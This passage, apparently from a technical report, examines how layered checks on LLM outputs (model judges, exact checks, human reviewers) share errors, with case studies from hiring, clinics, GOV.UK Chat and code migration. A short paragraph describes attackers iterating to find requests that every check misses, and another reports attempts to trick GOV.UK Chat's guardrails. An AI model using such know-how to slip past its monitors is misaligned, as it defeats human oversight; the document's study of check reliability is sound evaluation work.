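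Highlighting the differences between a draft and its source should make checking easier, and ease of checking probably determines whether an explanation helps. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. The highlighting has to show where the source conflicts with the draft, not just which passages are relevant. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the software highlighted the relevant sentences in each source, and physicians still took some of them as support for wrong answers. A direct comparison of drafts with and without highlighted conflicts would be more convincing than either result.

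The airline could sensibly start by routing doubtful answers to staff, having them enter the key facts first, and planting errors to measure how many they miss. Staff could also review a small random sample of the delivered answers, because routing leaves some unchecked.

### Filtering for scarce expert review

Some outputs need specialist reviewers, and more money doesn't easily provide more of them. An AI system can produce mathematical proofs much faster than specialists can read them, and most proofs of hard problems may be wrong. Nie, Ye and colleagues (October 2026) proposed a filter for this situation in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. It is designed to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the share of valid ones it rejects below a set limit, for example 5%.

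Their method, OSVerify, divides the work into steps:

1. The software splits a solution into parts and those parts into smaller ones.
2. A model looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in each part. It searches widely, so many of its suggestions are false alarms.
3. Another model call receives the full solution with one suggested error and decides whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The software repeats this 16 times for each suggestion.
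4. The filter rejects the solution if the share of votes against it on any single suggestion reaches a threshold.

Confirming a specific error should be easier than finding one. On research-level problems, the model gpt-oss-120b's AUROC rose from 0.68 when it judged whole solutions to 0.90 when it judged specific suggested errors.

The saving in expert time depends on how rare valid solutions are. With p for the share of solutions that are valid, a for the filter's false acceptance rate and r for its false rejection rate, an expert has to read

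1 + (1 − p)·a / (p·(1 − r))

solutions for each valid one found. The table uses the results for gpt-oss-120b on a set of university competition problems, with r set to its 5% limit, and assumes that 1 solution in 20 is valid.

| Filter | Invalid solutions rejected | Solutions read per valid one found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| Vote of 16 judges on the whole solution | 38.4% | 13.3 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 6.9 |
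| OSVerify with further training for the third step | 89.6% | 3.1 |

Across three sets of problems, OSVerify left 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than voting did, and 57% fewer with the extra training. These figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they used for the comparison. A strict limit on rejecting valid solutions can also make the filter useless. When the filter was not allowed to reject any valid solutions, the version without the extra training, using gpt-oss-120b, rejected no invalid competition solutions either.

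The method has also worked outside benchmarks. With stronger models, it found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that the researchers examined, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

The airline has the opposite problem, since its errors are rare. It would have to reverse the objective by limiting the share of wrong answers that skip review, then sending as few right answers to staff as possible. It could still have software suggest possible errors and staff confirm them. A reviewer who reads "The daughter's ticket may not be refundable" has one fact to look up. The airline should use planted errors to test whether these suggestions help, and include some that the software missed, because staff may stop looking for errors it doesn't suggest.

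## Working out the error rate of several checks together

The airline's exact checks, model judge and reviewers each miss some wrong answers. The error rate that customers experience depends on how many wrong answers all three miss. That number can't be worked out from the separate false acceptance rates alone, because checks that tend to miss the same answers catch few additional errors when combined.

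### When to multiply error rates

In the example of 10,000 answers, the first check let through 8,550 right answers and 200 wrong ones. Suppose the builder adds a second check that, on its own, also passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. How much it helps depends on how many of those 200 wrong answers it rejects.

| Relation between the two checks | Wrong answers delivered | Joint miss rate | Right answers delivered | Residual error rate |
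|---|---|---|---|---|
| They miss independently | 40 | 4% | 8,123 | 0.5% |
| The second passes 60% of the wrong answers that the first missed | 120 | 12% | 8,123 | 1.5% |
| They always agree | 200 | 20% | 8,550 | 2.3% |

In the first two rows, the second check rejects another 5% of the right answers, so the answer rate falls from 87.5% to about 82%. In the last row, it changes only the cost.

Multiplying miss rates is always correct if the second rate comes from wrong answers that have passed the first check. In the middle row, 20% × 60% gives the true joint miss rate of 12%. Multiplying two rates measured separately gives 20% × 20% = 4%, which is right only if the checks miss independently.

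Two checks that share nothing in their design may still not be independent, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose a quarter of the wrong answers are convincing, and each check passes 65% of those and 5% of the rest, or 20% overall. Even if the checks miss independently within each group, both will pass nearly 11% of all wrong answers, compared with 4% if they were fully independent. Calculating the joint miss rate separately for each kind of error reduces this problem, but only for differences the builder has thought of.

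For two checks with false acceptance rates a₁ and a₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula

joint miss rate = a₁a₂ + ρ√(a₁(1 − a₁)a₂(1 − a₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is 0 if they miss independently and, for checks with equal rates, 1 if they always agree. The middle row of the table corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The joint miss rate can never exceed the smaller of the two rates, but that still leaves a wide range. Two checks that miss 10% and 5% of wrong answers miss 0.5% together if they are independent, and up to 5% if they are not.

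### Common causes and the N-version experiment

A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Engineers often describe such failures with the beta factor, β, which Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, defines as the probability that a common cause also takes out the other safeguards when one fails. In the simplest model, n safeguards that each fail with probability a all fail together with probability

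βa + ((1 − β)a)ⁿ

Suppose a is 1% and β is 10%. Two safeguards then fail together about 0.11% of the time, and three about 0.10%. If the safeguards were independent, the rates would be 0.01% and 0.0001%. The third safeguard hardly helps because no number of safeguards can bring the rate below βa. To get below that limit, the builder has to remove the common cause.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs also fail from common causes. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. The promised gain in reliability depended on the assumption that the versions would fail independently.

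Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would imply joint failures on only about 126 inputs, a tenth of the number observed.

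Several students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, but not that it is useless.

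Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written by AI agents with models from several companies and in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped, since a single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a vote of three failed on 131. If the failures had been independent, a vote of three would have failed on fewer than one input in the million.

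Many of the agents' shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. An airline could have the same problem with a fare rule with two possible readings, since judges from different companies might all choose the wrong one. Rewriting the rule would remove that common cause, and it costs less than adding another judge.

### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to a large set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

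The 60% is how often the two models agree when both are wrong, so calculating a joint miss rate also requires knowing how often both are wrong. Suppose a judge answers each question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. If the judge is wrong on half the questions that the first model gets wrong, and the two agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the judge accepts 30% of the first model's wrong answers.

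Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a panel. Nine models from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information is

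effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This gives 2.2 votes for the nine judges. The number would stay below 1/ρ, or about 2.6, no matter how many judges of this kind were added.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, their answer was wrong 9.1% of the time.

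People often disagree about these sentence pairs, which may make the judges look more alike than they would on clearer questions. Kohli therefore also had the judges pick the better of two responses. The panel was right 92.7% of the time on this test but was still worth only 2.0 independent votes. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones make fewer errors, but if Kim and colleagues' result still applies, the remaining errors may be even more alike.

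The airline's further checks must miss no more than about 1 in 28 of the costly errors left after the exact checks. Two judges that each miss 19% of those errors would meet this limit if their misses were independent. If their misses had a correlation of 0.39, they would both miss nearly 10% of the errors, and about 1 answer in 5,200 would contain a costly error instead of 1 in 14,000. To meet the limit with that correlation, each judge could miss only about 8%.

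A panel also cannot pick a right answer that none of its members gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), so no vote or other method of choosing among their answers could get more than 94.8% right. A system that can decline to answer could avoid errors on those 17 problems, so the ceiling limits the share of questions it answers correctly but does not set a minimum for its residual error rate.

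Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often all of them fail. Estimates based on the pairs put the figure for these problems at 2.1% to 2.6%, about half the true rate. A small example shows how this can happen. Take four wrong answers and two different sets of three checks:

- In set A, all three checks miss the first answer. Each check also misses one of the other three answers, a different one each time.
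- In set B, all three checks catch the first answer. Each of the other three answers gets past two checks, a different pair each time.

In both sets, each check misses two of the four answers and each pair of checks shares one miss, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But the joint miss rate is 25% in set A and zero in set B. A builder with three or more checks therefore has to count the joint misses directly.

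The test format also affects the result. Chen took 79 science questions on which at least one model was always right in multiple-choice form. When the models had to write out their answers, they all failed on the same 10 questions. With only four options, one of many models will usually pick the right one, if only by luck. Multiple-choice tests therefore probably understate how often models fail together in an application that writes free text.

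In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model got 90.5% right, and a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not show which one. Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's lower score to correlated errors, since models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Equal weighting probably contributed too, since two models with accuracies below 60% counted as much as the best one.

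Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models by training small classifiers to judge from the models' internal activity whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The lower correlation doesn't help if the second model makes more errors.

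### Why one study found little overlap

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results. Peng and colleagues had judges decide whether a research report or the record of a coding agent's work met one requirement, and compared 2,458 decisions with human labels. The errors of three leading judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7) overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. They conclude that strong judges are not interchangeable.

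Whether an overlap of 16% is close to independence depends heavily on how many errors the judges make. The next table converts between overlap and correlation using approximate error rates. It assumes that overlap means the errors two judges share, divided by all the errors that either makes.

| Test | Errors per judge | Overlap if independent | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports (Peng and colleagues) | 8% | 4% | 16% | 0.2 |
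| Coding (Peng and colleagues) | 13% | 7% | 21% | 0.2 |
| Sentence pairs (Kohli) | 32% | 19% | 42% | 0.4 |

On this reading, Peng's judges made the same error about three times as often as independent judges would. Their errors were still less correlated than those of Kohli's judges.

Differences between the tasks could explain much of the remaining gap. Peng and colleagues removed requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, and ambiguity is a likely shared cause of errors. Kohli's sentence pairs included many on which people disagree.

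Peng's overlap also combines false acceptances with false rejections. On coding, GPT-5.4 often rejected work that met the requirement, while the other two judges were more likely to accept work that did not. The same piece of work cannot be both falsely rejected and falsely accepted, so mixing strict and lenient judges lowers the overlap. The lower overlap does not show that two lenient judges miss different errors, which is what a builder needs to know.

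Even different kinds of judge can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any reasoning. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the LLM verdicts gave the same wrong answer, whereas 50.3% would be expected if the judges erred independently.

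That figure covers only Jev's most confident errors, which are especially likely to have a shared cause. One possible cause is the human labels. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and the LLM judges all gave lower scores on average than the human raters. The raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria did not mention, and any judge that saw only the criteria would make the same "error". A builder who finds two judges making the same errors should therefore check the labels and the instructions before replacing a judge.

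Checks that work in different ways may share fewer errors. Yang found that a rule check and a model judge missed dangerous agent actions nearly independently of each other, but that two model judges tended to miss the same ones.

Figures like these describe ordinary cases and do not hold against someone trying to defeat the checks. An attacker looks for a request that every check misses and can then reuse it. If 1% of random attempts get past all the checks, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each rejection will probably need fewer attempts.

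### When voting works

With three checks, the builder can deliver an answer when at least two accept it, or only when all three do. This table uses three independent checks with the same rates as in the example.

| Rule | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Answer rate | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 20% | 5% | 87.5% | 2.3% |
| At least two of three accept | 10.4% | 0.7% | 90.4% | 1.2% |
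| All three accept | 0.8% | 14.3% | 77.2% | 0.1% |

A majority vote reduces both kinds of error. Requiring all three checks to accept stops far more wrong answers, but it also withholds more right ones. The stricter rule suits an airline when errors are costly and staff can take over the withheld requests. Correlation between the checks reduces the benefit of both rules. If the three checks always agreed, all three rows of the table would be the same.

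Models can also vote on the answer itself. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that uses this method on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER completed a task of this length without an error, using fairly small models that do not reason at length before answering.

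MAKER gives each move to a separate model call, which sees only the information needed for that move. It then samples answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If the right move has probability p and all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A model that is right 99% of the time would have almost no chance of getting a million moves right in a row. If each move needs a lead of three votes, the formula gives about one error per million moves, so the model would complete the puzzle about a third of the time. A lead of four votes raises that to 99%.

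Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one at every step. Suppose the model picks the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move 60% of the time. Requiring a lead of four votes then lowers the chance of choosing the right move to about 16%. One such step would probably ruin the whole run. MAKER's success suggests that the puzzle had practically no such steps, which is plausible because every move follows the same simple rules.

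MAKER also discards badly formatted answers instead of repairing them. Meyerson and colleagues argue that a formatting error may be a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong too, and that such answers are a source of correlated errors.

Voting on answers, like a majority vote among judges, removes random errors and reinforces consistent ones. When Peng and colleagues had one judge vote repeatedly on the same item, most of the improvement came within the first three to five votes.

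The airline can test in advance whether voting would help. It asks the assistant each test question 20 times and notes the most common answer. The share of questions on which that answer is wrong is roughly the error rate that voting would approach. Voting suits small decisions with few possible answers, such as whether a customer wants to change or cancel a flight. It is harder to use on free text, because MAKER counts two answers as the same vote only if they match exactly.

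A vote among different models works best if they are about equally accurate. In Chen's comparison, three answers from different models of similar accuracy did better than three answers from the best single model, by 2.7 percentage points on average. When Chen combined models regardless of their accuracy, a vote of three did worse on average than its best member, by 10 points on the harder questions.

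### Measuring the joint miss rate

A builder can measure the joint miss rate and the value of a new check on the same set of wrong answers:

1. Collect wrong answers without using the checks to find them. Staff can mark a random sample of everything the assistant writes. If the collection contains only errors that some check caught, the joint miss rate will be zero whatever the checks are like.
2. Run every check on every wrong answer, including answers that an earlier check has already rejected, and record each verdict.
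3. Count the wrong answers that all the checks accepted, separately for each severity grade, and calculate a confidence interval. If 10 of 200 wrong answers get past every check, the joint miss rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.4% to 9.0%.
4. Run the new check on the same answers and count how many of the joint misses it stops. Then run it on right answers that the existing checks accept, to see how many more it would withhold.
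5. Read the answers that still get through and look for a common cause, such as an ambiguous fare rule or a document that none of the checks can see.

In the fourth step, a check that looks worse on its own can be the better one to add. Suppose the existing checks let through 40 of 200 wrong answers, and the airline is choosing between another judge and a database lookup.

| New check | Misses on its own | Misses among the 40 | Joint miss rate with the new check |
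|---|---|---|---|
| Another judge | 30 of 200 (15%) | 24 | 12% |
| Database lookup | 80 of 200 (40%) | 16 | 8% |

The lookup misses far more errors in total, but more of the errors it catches are ones that the existing checks miss. Yang reports a real case of the reverse, in which extra rules improved a rule check on its own but caught nothing that three model judges had missed.

Showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 wrong answers, none of which gets past every check. At one costly error in 500 answers, collecting them takes 75 days of traffic. For the rarest failures, no realistic amount of testing is enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

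Between measurements, the airline can look for some shared errors without marking any answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a statement and its opposite, which for the airline might be "This ticket is refundable today" and "This ticket is not refundable today". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if both models accept both statements, they share an error. In their example, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs they also accept the true one. The test finds those six but misses the other four, because the models accept only the false statement, which looks the same as accepting only the true one. The models may therefore share many errors even when the test finds few.

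## Error rates measured in complete systems

The most direct way to measure the combined effect of several checks is to run the whole application with and without them and count the errors. Operators rarely do this because some users would receive unchecked answers. Most published figures therefore come from either experiments with artificial cases or live systems with all their checks switched on.

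### Prompt rules and human review in a hiring pipeline

*Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) reports a test of a system that rewrites a CV to suit a job description, then writes interview questions and gives feedback on the candidate's answers. An invented certificate in the CV can become the premise of an interview question, so Takano counted errors after the first step.

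The experiment used ten synthetic CVs, each paired with two job descriptions. A sheet for each CV listed all its claims, along with plausible skills and certificates that the candidate did not have. Each job description also asked for something missing from the CV, as bait. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the CV for each of the 20 pairs three times under three arrangements, making 180 runs:

- No mitigation. An ordinary prompt neither encouraged nor forbade invention.
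- Prompt rules. The prompt also told the model not to add unsupported facts, strengthen claims or hide gaps. These rules are part of the model's instructions, so they are not an external check.
- Human review. The model received the ordinary prompt, and a reviewer corrected the result against the sheet before the next step.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from another company, then checked for fabrications, meaning anything the original CV did not support. Inflated claims counted, as did claims that had lost a qualifier such as "basic".

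| | No mitigation | Prompt rules | Human review, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with at least one fabrication | 96.7% | 50.0% | 96.7% → 75.0% |
| Fabrications per output | 6.80 | 0.92 | 6.88 → 2.82 |

The prompt rules cost almost nothing and left fewer fabrications than the reviewer did, although the difference between 50% and 75% was not statistically significant. The reviewer was better at removing some kinds of fabrication than others:

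| Kind of fabrication | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity details, such as a name | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Listed skills or certificates the candidate lacked | 47 | 14 | 70% |
| Altered claims | 94 | 34 | 64% |
| Dropped qualifiers | 22 | 10 | 55% |
| Other new claims | 244 | 111 | 55% |

Of the 58 outputs that contained fabrications, the reviewer fully corrected 14. One of the two clean outputs contained a fabrication after the review.

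The data do not support Takano's argument that human review guarantees the removal of invented identities and that no prompt achieved this. The 60 outputs written under the prompt rules also contained no invented identities. Review caught all six that it faced, but six cases are too few for a guarantee, since a reviewer who misses one in three would still catch all six about 9% of the time. On bait, review reduced the share of outputs that claimed the missing requirement from 47% to 2%, compared with 5% under the prompt rules, but those last two figures represent only one output and three outputs.

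The main weakness is the use of only one reviewer, Takano, who also helped validate the Gemini judge on a sample of 20 outputs. Takano had a complete list of true claims, which most reviewers do not have, and the paper does not report how long the reviews took.

Takano recommends using both measures but never tested them together, so their combined effect can only be inferred. With the prompt rules alone, the 60 outputs contained 55 fabrications. If a reviewer removed each kind at the rates in the table, about 23 would remain, and between a fifth and a third of outputs would still contain at least one. The true figure could be higher, because fabrications that a model writes despite a ban may be harder to spot.

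Claude Fable 5, a newer model, still produced fabrications in 18 of 20 outputs with the ordinary prompt, though none were invented identities. The candidate's background also seemed to matter. Among four CVs that combined two specialties, Sonnet 4.6 changed roles or responsibilities about once per output when the specialties were close, such as design and web development, and about three times per output when they were far apart, such as law and translation-related work. This evidence is only suggestive because there was one CV at each distance, but a test set of conventional careers might miss this effect.

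### An experiment that tested two layers separately and together

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, measured the combination that the hiring experiment left out, although for a different task. Their system uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to carry out social science studies, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. It has two protective layers:

- Fixed code prepares the data and runs the statistics, instead of code that the model writes each time.
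- A human researcher must approve the question, the study design and the final paper. The first two approvals come before the researcher can see the results.

In the main experiment, three experts found critical failures in 72 of 100 runs without these layers and 16 of 100 with them. The 16 failures included five unsound causal designs, four questions that the data could not answer, three cases of fabricated references or facts, and three conclusions that did not match the results.

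A smaller experiment switched each layer on and off, with 20 runs for each combination:

| | No human approval | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the data code | 70% failed | 45% failed |
| Fixed data code | 35% failed | 20% failed |

Human approval lowered the failure rate by 25 percentage points without fixed code and by only 15 with it, which counts against Zhu and colleagues' tentative suggestion that the layers strengthen each other. Fixed code alone halved the failure rate from 70%, and human approval alone cut it by about a third. If the two layers worked independently, together they would lower it to about 22.5%, close to the 20% observed. However, 4 failures in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 44%, so the experiment cannot rule out substantial overlap between the layers.

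The 16% failure rate should also be reported with an answer rate. The experts found that 35% of the runs with both layers lacked a credible causal design, but only 16% counted as failures, so the failure rate probably leaves out flawed studies that the researcher stopped. The experiment did not record how much time the researchers spent on approvals.

### Checking claims for public funding

A programme in Portugal that reimburses people for energy-saving home improvements received about 80,000 applications, with an average of eleven documents each. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte et al., 2025) describes a system in which GPT-4o extracts values from invoices and other documents, and software compares them with the application form. The system marks items that match "No Verification Needed" and asks a reviewer to check those that differ.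 Reviewers make all final decisions.

The team tested about 7,000 fields from 200 applications. The system's output was accurate for 88% of the fields, and 76% needed no manual check. The 76% includes some outputs with obvious mistakes, such as a misplaced digit, so not all of these outputs were correct and safe to accept.

With 35 fields per application, 88% accuracy means about four errors per application. Most were spelling mistakes, false alarms or other errors that reviewers could easily recognise. The dangerous errors are mismatches the system fails to flag, because the reviewer may then skip the item. Marques and colleagues call these rare, but the whole programme involves about 2.8 million fields, so one missed mismatch per 1,000 fields would mean 2,800 in total. The sample weighted each category of home improvement equally, although heating and cooling systems account for almost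 half of the applications and water-saving measures for about 0.5%, so the overall rates in service could be different.

The model cost €0.09 per application, or about €7,200 for all 80,000. The system removes three quarters of the manual checks, but reviewers became only about 20% more productive, probably because much of their work consists of other tasks. Some reviewers also lost confidence in the system after seeing minor errors.

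The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. Marques and colleagues take this as a sign of fewer mistakes, but they had no comparison group, and the reviewers may have gained experience or received easier cases. Nobody measured how many funding decisions were wrong before or after the change.

The same team built a tool that summarises companies' applications for a different fund. The similarity between the model's summaries and the reviewers' rose from 0.77 when reviewers worked without the tool to 0.99 when they used it. The researchers present this as better alignment. A simpler explanation is that reviewers kept the model's text almost unchanged, in which case their agreement with the model does not show whether the summaries were right.

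### AI Consult, where the model checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, clinical officers see the patients and an LLM checks their work. The officers have three years of training and a supervised internship. As they write a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult uses GPT-4o to review it and shows green for no concern, yellow for advice or red for a serious problem. They have to acknowledge a red alert but may ignore its advice.

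*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated a sample of 5,666. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These figures and the published absolute reductions imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% and 49%.

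Physicians still found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the tool's last verdict on the treatment was green, compared with 68.1% where it was red. These rates are uncertain because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29). OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The benefit depended on whether clinicians acted on the alerts. In the first month, treatment errors fell by 4.3%, too little to distinguish from zero. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% in the other group, for whom the tool ran in "shadow mode", recording its results without displaying them. A builder can also run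 a new check in shadow mode to see what it would flag before anyone relies on it.

A randomised trial then tested whether AI Consult improved patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

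The trial did find better clinical notes and treatment plans. An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and not at all in 23.2%. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, which may have weakened its effect. The model cost $0.04 per patient.

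These results can be consistent because the first study counted treatment errors, which physicians found in about half of all visits, while the second counted treatment failures, which affected about one patient in 50. Most errors of this kind therefore probably do no visible harm within two weeks. A builder who assumes that every error a check prevents would have caused harm can greatly overestimate how much harm the check prevents.

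### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers the public's questions about British government services. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says the system removes unsuitable pages from its collection, searches the rest and routes each question to a type of response. One set of guardrails blocks inappropriate questions, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of an earlier test version built on Claude Sonnet 4, describes the answer check as a second model call that looks for unwanted advice, unsuitable language or tone, and poor quality. Staff do not read answers before users receive them. Users get links to the source pages and a reminder to check them.

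*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the pilots, where the system answered 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to the questions it answered, then out of 100 in-scope questions, about 79 received an accurate answer, 9 an inaccurate one and 12 none. The accuracy standard is strict, and many of the answers marked inaccurate covered only part of the question.

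The improvement from 76% to 90% cannot be credited to any one layer because the team changed the model, the search, the instructions and the handling of unclear questions between versions. The published results also do not include accuracy with the guardrails switched off.

The guardrails stopped all 508 recorded attempts to trick the system into an inappropriate answer. If the attempts were independent and typical, the true share of attempts that succeed would probably be below 0.6%. However, a determined attacker is not typical, and the count would miss successful attempts that nobody noticed.

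Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster ones. The system could show the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, but the Government Digital Service would first have to redesign some of its guardrails. Checking complete answers therefore makes users wait longer, in addition to costing money.

After a quiet release in March 2026, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports the same performance as in the recent pilot but gives no new error rate.

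### Code migrations with tests and reviewers

Large companies use LLMs to move old code to newer tools. Automated tests check the result, and then the code's owners review it. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,333 pull requests, which are proposed changes that the owners can accept (merge) or reject.

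The two migrations in the study had different checks. For a C++ build system, software checked the format of the model's output, built the project and ran its unit tests before opening a pull request. For Python packages, software could check only the configuration, the packaging and whether a program's help text still appeared. A wrong dependency could pass these checks and cause a failure only when the owner ran the program.

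| | C++ migration, with build and unit tests | Python migration, with partial checks |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

Among pull requests that received a decision, owners merged 81% of the C++ changes and 33% of the Python ones. Better checks probably explain part of the gap, because they left the owners with less to verify. But the C++ projects were also more alike, the two migrations mainly used different models, and an engineer helped with C++ reviews.

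None of these percentages is an error rate. Owners often ignored changes because the work was not urgent, and some rejected a pull request but used its contents. Owners rejected the Python change in 51 repositories. In 34 of these, they later completed the migration themselves, including 14 where they reused most of the model's work. Corchero and colleagues do not report how many merged changes turned out to be faulty, which a builder would need to know.

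The team estimates that the merged changes saved well over a thousand person-days of manual work. The cost of running the model was negligible by comparison, and the main constraint became the time owners needed to review, test and deploy the changes.

Google's published results on code migration also don't report how many errors got past tests and reviewers. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 migrations in which the model generated 74% of 595 submitted changes. Developers estimated that they saved half their time. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) explains that edits go through repeated tests and then the same human review as any other code.

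### Which combinations have been measured

| System | What counts as an error | Rate without the checks | Rate with the checks | Each layer tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring pipeline | A CV with any fabrication | 97% | 50% with prompt rules, 75% with review | Yes, but never together |
| Social science studies | A run with a critical failure | 70% | 20% | Yes, alone and together |
| Public funding | A wrong funding decision | Unknown | Unknown | No |
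| AI Consult | A visit with a treatment error | 57% | 49% | Only one added check |
| GOV.UK Chat | An answer below the publishing standard | Unknown | 10% | No |
| Bloomberg migrations | A faulty change that owners merged | Unknown | Unknown | No |

Only the social science experiment measured two layers alone and in combination, with 20 runs for each arrangement. None of these studies measured the airline's planned combination of exact checks, a model judge and a human reviewer this way. Any estimate for that combination has to come from separate measurements, and the checks may miss the same errors.

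Averaging the figures would not fill the gap, because they count different things. The unit matters even within one study. In the hiring experiment, the same review removed 59% of fabrications but reduced the share of CVs with any fabrications by only 22%, because most CVs contained several.

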